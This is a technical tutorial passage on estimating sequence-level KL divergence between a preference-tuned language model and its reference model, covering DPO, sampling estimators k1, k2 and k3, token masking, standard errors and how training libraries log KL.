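# Estimating sequence-level KL divergence between a preference-tuned model and its reference

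## What sequence-level KL measures and why it has to be estimated

Sequence-level KL divergence measures how far a language model has moved from an earlier version of itself, judged over whole responses. Developers usually build a chat model by pre-training it on a large body of text, fine-tuning it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then adjusting it using judgments about which of two answers people prefer. The model produced by the last stage is the policy, π. The fixed model that stage started from, normally the supervised fine-tuned one, is the reference model, π_ref. A policy that drifts too far from the reference can lose the reference's variety and fluency, or exploit errors in the training signal. Researchers usually measure this drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a general measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

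Both models assign a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. The log-ratio of a response is log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), which is positive where tuning made the response more likely and negative where tuning made it less likely. Sequence KL is the mean log-ratio over the responses that the policy itself produces:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

This mean is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the same divergence is a number about 44% larger in bits. The formula covers a single prompt, but Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that in practice researchers report an average over a collection of prompts. The result therefore depends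 on which prompts are used. For example, a policy tuned on summaries may differ greatly from its reference model when summarizing but only slightly when doing arithmetic.

Swapping the two models gives a different quantity. The sequence KL defined above is the reverse KL. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages log π_ref − log π over responses from the reference model. For example, suppose both models have a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, and draw each token independently. The policy produces A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, while the reference model produces each with probability 0.5. For one token, the reverse KL is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.193 nats, and the forward KL is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.223 nats.

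The gap is small in this case but has no upper limit. If tuning had made the policy always produce A, the reverse KL would be ln 2, or 0.693 nats, but the forward KL would be infinite, because the reference model still produces B half the time. Reverse KL is large when the policy favors responses to which the reference model assigns low probability, while forward KL is large when the policy has dropped responses that the reference model still gives. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that evaluating reverse KL requires fresh samples from the policy, whereas forward KL needs only samples from the reference model. Because the reference model stays fixed, a researcher can draw the reference samples once and reuse them for every checkpoint.

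Either way, the result is an average and does not determine the log-ratios of individual responses. In the toy example, one in five policy tokens is a B, with a log-ratio of −0.916, although the mean is positive. Samandar, Martin Barandiaran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Kullback–Leibler divergence*, make the same point for cosmology, where a large divergence does not determine how often a single draw will favor the wrong model, and the one observable universe provides only one draw. They also collect the thresholds that physicists have used for a meaningful divergence, from 0.1 to about 4.6 nats, and conclude that such values do not by themselves transfer from one analysis to another. There is no reason to expect a universal threshold for language models either.

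### What beta leaves open

Anyone who has run direct preference optimization (DPO) has already chosen a number, beta, that looks as if it should settle the matter. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a separate reward model to the preference data and then trains the policy to maximize reward minus β · KL(π‖π_ref), so that a larger beta means a stiffer penalty on drift. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same objective. Its best policy has a closed form: π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), where r is the reward. Solving for r gives beta times the log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so the prompt term cancels. That leaves a loss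 that needs no reward model:

L = −log σ( β[log π(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x)] − β[log π(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here σ is the logistic function, y_w is the preferred response, and y_l is the rejected one. Training averages the loss over a fixed dataset of such pairs. The implicit reward of a response is beta times its log-ratio.

The derivation starts from an objective with a KL penalty, but the final loss has no measured KL term. The training code scores stored responses and never has to sample from the policy. The loss also depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so the loss does not change if both fall by the same amount.

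Song and colleagues prove that the DPO loss can fail to bound the divergence. Their construction has three possible responses, of which the reference model produces only two. For example, the reference model might give the responses probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the policy 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The first two responses then have equal log-ratios, so the DPO loss on any pair made from them is the same as before training. The reverse KL, however, is infinite, because the policy sometimes produces a response that the reference model cannot. Real language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so the infinity is a limiting case, but a reference probability of e^−1000 for the third response would still put the divergence at about 20 nats without changing the loss.

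Experiments by Song and colleagues show that the DPO loss alone can leave a large divergence between a model and its reference model. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, with summaries capped at 53 tokens, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with DPO had a KL divergence of 44.9 nats from its reference. Adding an explicit KL penalty, computed on the policy's own samples, reduced the divergence to 27.1 nats and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 42% to 46%.

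A smaller beta does not reliably mean a larger drift either. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at several values of beta with the learning rate fixed. KL per token rose from 0.54 at a beta of 0.01 to 0.83 at 0.002, as the usual reading predicts, but at still smaller values the policy barely left the reference model. This happens because the gradient of the loss contains a factor of beta. At the first step, the gradient with respect to the margin (the difference between the two log-ratios) has size β/2, so a tiny beta also means tiny updates. Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW hide part of this effect, but Kruzhilov still found it under AdamW when beta was very small.

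The loss curve is no better a guide to KL, since the loss depends on beta and the margin only through their product. A margin of 100 at a beta of 0.01 gives the same loss as a margin of 50 at 0.02. Kruzhilov found two runs with nearly identical validation losses whose KL differed about threefold, and on another dataset a pair whose KL differed about tenfold. These were small models trained with low-rank adapters, and the ratios may well differ in other settings, but the dependence on the product holds for any model trained with this loss. The realized KL, the divergence a trained policy actually has, therefore has to be measured after training.

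### Too many responses to sum

Computing sequence-level KL exactly requires summing a term for every possible response. Amini and colleagues note that the set of all finite strings is infinite, and that we should not expect an efficient exact algorithm for neural language models because the problem is already hard for some much simpler finite-state models. Even with a length limit, the sum is finite but far too large to compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. Computing the log-ratio for a single response, however, takes only one pass through each model. Researchers therefore estimate the mean log-ratio from a sample of responses, and the estimate varies with the sample.

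The sum does have structure that an estimator can use. A language model generates text one token at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The token that ends the response counts like any other. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-ratio of a response is the sum of its token log-ratios:

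log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) = Σ_t [log π(y_t|x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t)]

where y_<t, the prefix, is everything generated before step t. Now average over responses from the policy, one step at a time. Tokens after step t do not enter that step's term, and their probabilities sum to one, so they drop out. Hold the prefix fixed and average over the next token alone: the result is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that prefix. It remains to average over the prefixes that the policy produces and to add up the steps:

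KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_t E_{y_<t ~ π} [ KL( π(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π_ref(·|x, y_<t) ) ]

This is the chain rule for KL divergence, a textbook result that *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) states for general distributions. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) derives it for fixed-length texts, and *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) gives the version for variable-length responses.

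Each next-token divergence is a sum over one vocabulary, which a computer can calculate exactly. The average over prefixes is infeasible to compute exactly because the number of prefixes grows exponentially with length. This average weights each prefix by how often the policy produces it. Suppose the toy models agreed completely after a first token A but differed by 2 nats after a first token B. The policy starts with B one time in five, so the second step would contribute 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 nats. If the policy never produced B, the disagreement would contribute nothing, however large it was.

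In the original toy example, the steps are independent, so each step contributes 0.193 nats whatever the prefix, and there is no need to average over prefixes. A 100-token response therefore has a sequence KL of 19.3 nats, or 27.8 bits, and a forward KL of 22.3 nats, both computed without enumerating the 2^100 possible strings. This shortcut doesn't work for real models, although their divergence also accumulates as responses get longer.

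### Responses from another source

Both the definition and the chain rule average over responses from the policy. A DPO run, however, comes with thousands of responses already on disk, in the preference dataset, and the training code computes their log-ratios anyway. Those responses came from other models, or from people, or from the reference model before tuning began. Call the distribution behind them μ. To see what their mean log-ratio measures, add and subtract log μ(y|x):

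log π − log π_ref = (log μ − log π_ref) − (log μ − log π)

Averaged over responses from μ, each bracket is a KL divergence in its own right, and therefore

E_μ[log π − log π_ref] = KL(μ‖π_ref) − KL(μ‖π)

If both divergences are finite, the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from a distribution μ is KL(μ‖π_ref) − KL(μ‖π), where π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. The average is positive when the policy is closer to μ than the reference model is, and negative when it is further away. If μ is the policy, the second term is zero and the result is the sequence KL. If μ is the reference model, the first term is zero and the result is minus the forward KL. *From r to Q* (2024) uses this last case to explain why implicit rewards tend to fall during DPO training that starts from a supervised fine-tuned model.

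In the toy, changing only how often the source of the text produces A gives the following, in nats:

| Share of A under μ | KL(μ‖π_ref) per token | KL(μ‖π) per token | Mean log-ratio per token | Over 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the reference model) | 0 | 0.223 | −0.223 | −22.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.105 | −0.085 | −8.5 |
| 0.8 (the policy) | 0.193 | 0 | 0.193 | 19.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.037 | 0.331 | 33.1 |

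Every row uses the same two models. Text with a larger share of A than the policy produces raises the average above the true divergence. When the share is about 0.66, the average is zero, even though the policy's true divergence from its reference model is 19.3 nats.

The identity is old in other fields. In the theory of gambling, μ holds the true winning chances of the horses in a race, π_ref the chances implied by the bookmaker's odds, and π the fractions of a stake that a gambler bets on each horse. Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister (2019), in *Gambling and Rényi Divergence*, give a formula for the expected growth of the gambler's log wealth, which with fair odds is exactly this difference of divergences. The expected growth is positive when π is closer to μ than π_ref is, but its size doesn't measure how far π is from π_ref. Economists use the same difference to choose between two imperfect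 models of one dataset. *Does Calibration Pick the Right Model?* (2026) does this for models of income risk. Choosing a model requires comparing the two distances from μ, but measuring drift requires the distance between the policy and its reference, and the difference is a good substitute for that only when μ is close to the policy.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the general form of a correction that works in principle, which is to multiply each sampled term by the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the distribution it came from. That second probability is unknown for human-written text. Even when it is known, *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) warns that the weights lead to high variance for long sequences. In the toy example, more than half of the policy's 100-token strings contain at least 80 A's, but the reference model produces such a string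 less than once in a billion draws. A reweighted average over any feasible number of reference samples would therefore almost certainly include none of these strings.

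## Averaging log-ratios over sampled responses

The simplest way to estimate sequence-level KL is to sample responses from the policy, compute the log-ratio of each, and take the average. The responses need no reweighting because they come from the policy itself. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, calls the log-ratio of a single sample k1.

The average is unbiased. Each sampled response has an expected log-ratio equal to the KL, and the expectation of an average is the average of the expectations, so for n responses y_1, …, y_n to a prompt x

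E[ (1/n) Σ_i (log π(y_i|x) − log π_ref(y_i|x)) ] = KL(π‖π_ref)

This holds for any n, including one, whether or not the two models are close. It requires complete responses sampled from the policy's unmodified distribution.

k1 also needs very little information: one log-probability per token from each model. Schulman counts this among the reasons to estimate a KL by sampling even where an exact sum is possible, since code that uses the KL only as a diagnostic need not store whole distributions. For 256 responses of 200 tokens, k1 uses about 100,000 numbers. The full next-token distributions, with a vocabulary of 50,000, would come to about 5 billion.

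### From responses to a number

Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* gives the procedure in a few lines of code. The policy generates a response to each prompt. Both models then process the same tokens, and the code takes each model's log-probability for each token in the response. It sums these over the response for each model, subtracts one sum from the other, and averages the differences over responses and prompts.

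Lambert's sketch leaves out the bookkeeping that decides which tokens enter the sum, and mistakes there can easily change the sign of the result. Here is a short response with made-up log-probabilities:

| Position | log π | log π_ref | Log-ratio | In the sum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | −2.1 | −1.6 | −0.5 | No |
| First response token | −0.2 | −0.9 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Second response token | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | Yes |
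| End-of-sequence token | −0.3 | −1.2 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Padding | −5.0 | −3.0 | −2.0 | No |

The correct log-ratio is 1.7. Summing every row gives −0.8.

The log-ratio excludes prompt tokens and, in a conversation with several turns, the user's later messages, because the policy did not generate them. The documentation for PyTorch's reinforcement learning library describes a KL function that counts only the assistant's tokens by default.

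Padding tokens are filler that makes the responses in a batch the same length. Both models still assign them log-probabilities, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns in its example code that they may carry KL penalties. The usual remedy is a mask of ones and zeros that marks which tokens to count. The code in *RL Implementation & Practice*, another lecture in Lambert's course, multiplies the token log-probabilities by such a mask before summing them.

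The sum should include the end-of-sequence token. In the example, leaving it out would reduce the log-ratio from 1.7 to 0.8. Many scripts also use this token as padding, so a mask that removes every copy to exclude padding also removes the one that ends the response. The mask should keep the first copy after the response and drop the rest.

A response that reaches the length limit is cut off before its end token, so the average estimates the KL over truncated responses. This can't exceed the KL over complete responses, because each token position adds zero or more to the KL under the chain rule. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, treat the effect of truncation as a separate bias when they estimate entropy from sampled responses. This bias shrinks only as the limit rises, not with more samples.

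### How far off the average is

For n independent responses to one prompt, the variance of the average log-ratio is the variance of a single log-ratio divided by n. The standard deviation of this average, or standard error, is therefore proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many responses.

In the toy example, a token's log-ratio is 0.470 for an A and −0.916 for a B. Since A occurs four times in five, the log-ratio of a single token has a standard deviation of 0.555 nats. Variances of independent tokens add, so the log-ratio of a 100-token response has a standard deviation of about 5.5 nats around its mean of 19.3. One response therefore gives only a rough estimate, but the average over 256 responses has a standard error of 0.35 nats, just under 2% of the true value.

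For real models the standard deviation of the log-ratio is not known in advance, but when the two distributions are close, the variance of one log-ratio is about twice the KL. To see why, let δ be the log-ratio of a response sampled from the policy. The reference model's probabilities sum to one, so the average of e^(−δ) over the policy's responses is exactly 1. For small δ, e^(−δ) is approximately 1 − δ + δ²/2, so the average of δ must be about half the average of δ². The average of δ is the KL, and its square is negligible when the KL is small, so the average of δ² is nearly the variance.

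*Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves a version of the rule that the variance of the log-ratio is about twice the KL, with an error that shrinks as the cube of the largest log-ratio. *The Projected Power Method* (2016), a paper on aligning images and shapes, bounds the relative error by a constant times the square root of a bound on the KL, provided that no outcome is too improbable under either distribution. Nearly all whole responses from a language model are extremely improbable, so they do not meet such conditions, and for sequences the rule is only a rough guide for planning. In the toy example, the variance is 1.6 times the KL at every length. For a DPO-tuned GPT-2, Amini and colleagues report an average of 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16. If those figures describe an average over their 512 prompts with one response each, a single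 log-ratio has a standard deviation of about 3.6 nats, close to the 3.7 that the rule gives.

Under the rule, the standard error as a fraction of the KL is √(2/(n·KL)). The table applies this with a normal approximation, on the assumption that every prompt has the same KL:

| True KL (nats) | Standard deviation of one log-ratio | Standard error, 256 responses | Chance of a negative average, 256 responses | Responses for a 10% standard error |
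|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.0028 | 36% | 200,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.0088 | 13% | 20,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.028 | 0.02% | 2,000 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.088 | negligible | 200 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.28 | negligible | 20 |

A larger drift produces noisier individual readings and is still easier to measure, because the KL grows faster than its standard error.

### Variation among prompts

Prompts do not in fact all have the same KL, and the differences add to the error. An average over P prompts, with M responses to each, has variance

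(B + W/M) / P

where B is the variance of the true KL from prompt to prompt, and W is the variance of the log-ratio among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives this formula for test scores, with questions in place of prompts. More responses per prompt reduce only the second term, and Miller advises that once W/M is far below B, further responses have little effect.

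Suppose the KL averages 20 nats, with a standard deviation of 8 nats among prompts and 6 nats among responses to one prompt. The standard error from 1,024 responses is then 0.31 nats with one response to each of 1,024 prompts, 0.53 with four to each of 256, and 1.02 with sixteen to each of 64. When suitable prompts are plentiful, sampling one response to each gives the most precise estimate for a fixed number of responses. Cheng and colleagues sampled M = 100 responses to each of P = 100 prompts, and their error bound depends on √(1/P + 1/(PM)). The first term under the root is a hundred times the second, so sampling more responses per prompt would barely reduce the bound.

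Treating all the responses as independent makes the standard error too small. Responses to one prompt share that prompt's KL, so sixteen of them provide less information about the average KL across prompts than sixteen responses to different prompts would. In the example with 64 prompts, dividing the overall standard deviation of 10 nats by √1,024 gives 0.31, less than a third of the true standard error. Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one in a real test where several questions concerned the same passage.

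The remedy is to average the log-ratios within each prompt first. The standard error is then the standard deviation of these prompt averages divided by √P, where P is the number of prompts. A 95% confidence interval is the overall mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Reports should give this interval along with P and the number of responses per prompt.

A bootstrap, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the data, must also redraw whole prompts with all their responses. Cheng and colleagues do this with 2,000 redraws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that a bootstrap over correlated rows understates the variance just as a naive formula does. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary when a simple average covers many questions. The formula is less reliable with few prompts, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises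 against intervals based on the normal approximation for fewer than a few hundred datapoints.

All this assumes that the prompts represent a wider population. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that only the variation among answers matters if a researcher cares about just one fixed list of prompts. The standard error for the 64 prompts then drops to 0.19 nats, but the result applies only to those prompts.

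A comparison of two policies against the same reference model should use the same prompts for both and compute a confidence interval on the prompt-by-prompt differences. Prompts with a high KL for one policy probably have a high KL for the other too, and that shared variation cancels in the differences. Suppose two policies like the one in the example are measured on 256 prompts with one response each, and their true KLs have a correlation of 0.9 across prompts. The standard error of the difference is 0.88 nats if the analysis ignores the pairing and 0.58 if it uses it. With four responses per prompt, the paired standard error falls to 0.35. Extra responses help more here than they did for a single policy because most of the remaining variation is among responses. Wang found the same pattern in paired comparisons of test scores, where noise from the sampled answers typically exceeded noise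 from the choice of questions.

### Negative averages

An average of log-ratios can be negative even though a KL divergence can't, because the policy still produces some responses that tuning made less likely. When the models are close, nearly half of the sampled responses are of this kind. With a true KL of 0.01 nats, a single log-ratio has a standard deviation of 0.14, fourteen times its mean. Averaging 256 responses reduces the standard error to 0.0088, so zero is 1.13 standard errors below the true value and about 13% of averages come out negative. But in the toy example at 100 tokens, fewer than one response in a thousand has a negative log-ratio, and a negative average over 256 responses is effectively impossible.

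An isolated negative estimate near zero is therefore not a sign of a bug, but chance does not explain estimates that stay negative as the sample grows.

Replacing a negative average with zero gives a possible KL value but biases the estimate upward, because it raises the averages that fall below zero and leaves the high ones unchanged. With 256 responses and a true KL of 0.01, the expected value of the clipped average is 0.0106, about 6% too high. At a true KL of 0.001, it is 0.0017, about 70% too high. Averaging clipped estimates from many batches does not remove this bias, because each estimate is too high on average.

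Clipping earlier in the calculation distorts the estimate far more. If the code sets negative per-response log-ratios to zero before averaging, the expected estimate is about 0.06 when the true KL is 0.01. In the toy example, clipping each token's log-ratio gives 37.6 nats for a 100-token response instead of 19.3.

It is better to report the estimate unchanged, with its confidence interval. An average of −0.004 with a standard error of 0.0088 has a 95% interval from −0.021 to 0.013. KL divergence cannot be negative, but the upper end indicates that it is probably below about 0.013 nats on these prompts.

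### Where the plain average is enough

Many DPO runs end with a KL of several nats or tens of nats, where k1 works well with ordinary sample sizes. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024), a comparison of DPO-type methods, measures KL by summing log-probability differences over sampled responses, although it samples at a reduced temperature. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) samples one response to each of 256 prompts (32 for its largest model) and sums exact next-token divergences. With those sample sizes, k1 would have standard errors of 0.35 and 0.98 nats in the 100-token toy example, where the KL is 19.3 nats.

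The KLs of the two summarization models that Song and colleagues trained, 44.9 and 27.1 nats, are easy to tell apart. Under the rule, with 256 responses from each model, the 17.8-nat gap would have a standard error of roughly 0.75 nats. Variation among prompts would raise the standard error, but that variation would have to be very large to hide the gap. Differences are much harder to detect during the first steps of training, or between two checkpoints whose KLs differ by a few hundredths of a nat.

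A large KL is easy to measure only if it is spread over many responses. In the earlier three-response example, the whole KL of about 20 nats comes from one response, which the policy produces 2% of the time and whose log-ratio is about 996. The standard deviation of k1 is about 140 nats, whereas the rule gives 6. A sample of 50 has a 36% chance of missing that response, in which case the average is −0.02 and the estimated standard error is zero. Bootstrapping can't fix this because it only redraws responses already in the sample. Real log-ratios are rarely so extreme, but it is worth checking the largest few before trusting an interval, because the sample is too small if a handful of responses supply most of the average.

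## Low-variance estimators from RLHF code

The average log-ratio, k1, is noisiest relative to the KL it estimates when the policy has barely moved from the reference model. Schulman proposed two replacements, k2 and k3, which need only the same two log-probabilities. Libraries for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) now offer them to keep a policy near its reference during training, so a researcher who uses a library function to measure a DPO model may well be computing k3. Whether k3 is a good choice depends on how large the KL is and whether the code applies it to single tokens or whole responses.

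### Half the squared log-ratio

k2 is half the square of the log-ratio. It uses the approximation behind the variance rule in the previous section: when two models are close, the mean log-ratio is about half the mean of its square. In that situation nearly half of the k1 values are negative, and the average is what remains after large positive and negative values cancel. k2 is never negative, so there is nothing to cancel.

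Schulman explains the small bias by writing both quantities as averages of some function f of the ratio r = π_ref/π. The KL is the average of −log r over the policy's samples, and k2 averages ½(log r)². Near r = 1, any such average is approximately

E[f(r)] ≈ f(1) + f′(1)·E[r − 1] + ½f″(1)·E[(r − 1)²]

Both functions are zero at r = 1, and both have a second derivative of 1 there. The first-order term in each expansion around r = 1 averages to zero because r has a mean of 1. The two averages therefore agree to second order in r − 1.

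Those terms can make k2 too high or too low on average, and a larger sample does not reduce the error. For two normal distributions with equal variance and a KL of K, k2 averages K + K²/2, which is too high. In the toy example, where the policy produces A with probability 0.8 and the reference model with probability 0.5, k2 averages 0.172 nats per token against a true value of 0.193, which is 11% too low.

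### A correction with mean zero

k3 keeps k1 and adds a term that is zero on average. The mean of r over the policy's samples is 1, as in the derivation of the variance rule, provided that the policy gives some probability to everything the reference model can produce. Since r − 1 therefore has a mean of zero, the estimator

−log r + λ(r − 1)

is unbiased for any constant λ. Statisticians call such an added term a control variate. It can reduce the variance because r is large where k1 is low, so the two partly offset each other. The best λ depends on both distributions and is hard to calculate in general. Schulman chose λ = 1, which gives

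k3 = (r − 1) − log r

This choice guarantees that k3 is never negative, because k3 is the vertical gap between the line r − 1 and the curve log r. The curve touches the line at r = 1 and lies below it everywhere else.

In the toy example, an A has a ratio of 0.625 and a B has a ratio of 2.5. The estimator k1 is 0.470 for an A and −0.916 for a B, while k3 is 0.095 for an A and 0.584 for a B. Both estimators average 0.193 nats when A occurs four times in five, but the k3 values are much closer together, so the standard deviation for one token falls from 0.555 to 0.195 nats.

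Schulman compared the estimators on ten million samples from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. With means 0.1 apart, the true KL is 0.005 nats. A single k1 value had a standard deviation of 20 times the true KL, compared with 1.42 times for both k2 and k3. The bias of k2 was 0.2%. With means 1 apart, the true KL is 0.5 nats. In that case, k1, k2 and k3 had standard deviations of 2, 1.73 and 1.7 times the true KL, and k2 was 25% too high. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared strictly better than k2.

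When the KL is small, k3 needs far fewer samples than k1. Its standard deviation is 1.42 times the KL, so about 200 samples give a standard error of 10% of the KL, however small the KL is. At a KL of 0.01 nats, k1 needs about 20,000 samples for the same precision. k3 can therefore detect movement in a checkpoint from the first steps of a DPO run that noise would hide with k1.

However, a better estimator reduces only the noise among responses to the same prompt. In the earlier example with 1,024 prompts and one response to each, the standard error was 0.31 nats. Removing all the noise among responses would lower it only to 0.25, because the KL divergence also varies between prompts.

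The same construction gives r log r − (r − 1) as an estimator of the forward KL from policy samples. In the toy example it is 0.081 for an A and 0.791 for a B, and it averages 0.223 nats, the correct forward KL per token. For a real model, summing this expression over tokens gives something slightly different from the sequence-level forward KL, because the prefixes come from the policy, while the forward KL weights each prefix by how often the reference model produces it.

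### Where the correction adds noise

Schulman tested the estimators only up to a KL of half a nat. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* also found lower errors for k3 than for k1 in simulations with 100 possible outcomes, but the random distributions it used again imply a KL of around half a nat. Many DPO runs end with a KL of tens of nats, where k3 can have higher errors than k1.

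The variance of k3 is

Var(k3) = Var(k1) + Var(r) − 2[KL(π‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π)]

The last term comes from the covariance between r and k1. Multiplying by r turns an average over the policy's samples into an average over the reference model's samples, so the mean of r · k1 is minus the forward KL. The product of the means of r and k1 is the reverse KL, so the covariance is minus the sum of the two divergences. k3 therefore has lower variance than k1 only if the variance of r is less than twice that sum.

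For normal distributions with equal variance, both divergences equal K and the variance of r is e^(2K) − 1. The condition becomes e^(2K) < 1 + 4K, which holds only when K is below about 0.63 nats. The following table uses the exact formulas to extend Schulman's test to larger KLs. Its standard deviations are for one sample and are given as multiples of the true KL.

| True KL (nats) | k1 | k2 | k3 | Bias of k2 | Samples that supply half the mean of r |
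|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 20 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.25% | nearly 1 in 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.73 | 1.70 | 25% | 1 in 6 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 50% | 1 in 13 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 3.5 | 30 | 250% | 1 in 1,300 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 6.5 | 24 million | 1,000% | 1 in 8 billion |

The last column shows where the noise comes from. The mean of r is always 1, but as the distributions move apart, most of that mean comes from a few very rare samples where r is enormous.

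A different λ would reduce the variance. In this normal case the best value is 2K/(e^(2K) − 1), which is 0.995 at a KL of 0.005, 0.58 at 0.5 and less than 0.001 at 5, where the best estimator is almost k1. Schulman's choice of λ = 1 is close to the best when the two models nearly coincide and gets steadily worse as they diverge.

### Tokens or whole responses

Two estimators for language models share the name k3. Whole-response k3 computes (r − 1) − log r once, where r is the product of the response's token ratios. Token-summed k3 computes (r_t − 1) − log r_t at each token and sums the results. The token log-ratios add up to log r, so the two estimators differ only in the correction, which is r − 1 in the first and the sum of the r_t − 1 terms in the second.

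Both estimators are unbiased. *A Comedy of Estimators* proves this for the token sum. For any prefix, the token ratio r_t has a mean of 1 when the next token is sampled from the policy, so every correction averages to zero and only the log-ratio of the response remains.

Their noise is very different. These are the results for a single 100-token response in the toy example, where the true KL is 19.3 nats:

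| Estimator | Expected value (nats) | Standard deviation (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 19.3 | 5.5 |
| k2, summed over tokens | 17.2 | 1.2 |
| k3, summed over tokens | 19.3 | 2.0 |
| k2, whole response | 201 | 107 |
| k3, whole response | 19.3 | 4.9 billion |

The token sum works well here because each token's KL is only 0.193 nats, far inside the range where k3 has lower variance than k1. The sum's variance is about an eighth of k1's, so it takes about an eighth as many responses to reach the same precision.

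The whole-response version applies k3 to the probability ratio for the entire response, where the KL is 19.3 nats. For one token, the mean of r² is 0.8 × 0.625² + 0.2 × 2.5² = 1.5625. Because the tokens are independent, their means multiply, so for 100 tokens the mean of r² is 1.5625^100, or about e^44.6. Whole-response k3 is less noisy than k1 for toy responses of one or two tokens, but noisier for three or more.

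k2 has a similar problem with whole responses, though in its case the damage is bias. Squaring a log-ratio of about 19 and halving it gives a number near 200, which no amount of sampling will bring down to 19.3.

### Ratios that never appear in the sample

A standard deviation of 4.9 billion suggests wild readings, but whole-response k3 usually gives a calm and plausible number. Averaged over the same responses, the two estimators satisfy

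average k3 − average k1 = average r − 1

Because r is always positive, whole-response k3 is never more than 1 nat below k1. It comes close to that limit when the sample contains none of the rare responses with large ratios.

In the toy example, 98% of the mean of r comes from strings with at least 40 B's, which the policy produces about once in 280,000 responses. The average of r in a sample of 256 responses is therefore almost always close to zero, so k3 averages about 18.3 nats while k1 averages about 19.3. The two estimators have almost the same spread within the sample, so the confidence interval looks normal and does not show that these strings are missing.

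If a string with 40 B's did appear, its k3 value would be about 4,700 nats and would raise the average of 256 responses by 18 nats. The estimator is unbiased only because such extremely rare overestimates offset underestimates in nearly every sample.

The token sum has the same weakness at individual positions. Suppose the reference model starts half of its answers with "Sure" and half with "I", and tuning has reduced the second opening to one answer in a million. The KL at this position is 0.693 nats. On nearly every sample k1 is 0.693, but k3 is only 0.193, because the ratio for "Sure" is 0.5 and the correction subtracts half a nat. About one answer in a million starts with "I", where the ratio is 500,000, and these rare samples bring the expected value of k3 up to 0.693.

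In the token sum, the limit of 1 nat applies to each token, so the shortfall can accumulate. A response with 20 positions like this one would have a KL of 13.9 nats and a typical k3 estimate of 3.9. Preference tuning can plausibly create such positions, since it may nearly eliminate an opening or phrase that the reference model often used. The toy example has the same mild difference at every token, which is about as favorable to k3 as a real model is likely to get.

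A script can easily check for this problem by reporting both k1 and k3, which use the same log-probabilities. Their difference is the average sum of r_t − 1, which should be zero to within its standard error, about 0.47 nats in the toy example with 256 responses. If k3 is lower than k1 by many standard errors, either the sample lacks the large ratios or the responses did not come from the policy's own distribution. In the first case, k1 is the better guide. Missing the rare "I" barely changes k1, because the logarithm turns a ratio of 500,000 into a log-ratio of about −13.

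### What the libraries compute and log

Four widely used libraries all work with individual tokens, but they differ in what they do with the token values.

*GRPO Trainer* documents how TRL, Hugging Face's training library, implements group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. The trainer computes k3 at each token, and the loss averages these values over all the tokens in a group's responses. The KL coefficient is zero by default, and the trainer logs a KL only if the user sets it to a nonzero value.

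Hugging Face describes the logged number as the average KL over generated responses but does not specify whether the KL for each response is a sum or a mean over its tokens. In the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a user's logged KL rises from about 0.0004 to about 0.0006. Values that small suggest a mean, although a sum could also be small early in training. If the number is a mean over all the tokens in a batch, multiplying it by the average response length, which the trainer also logs, gives the average token-summed k3. This does not work if the code averages within each response first.

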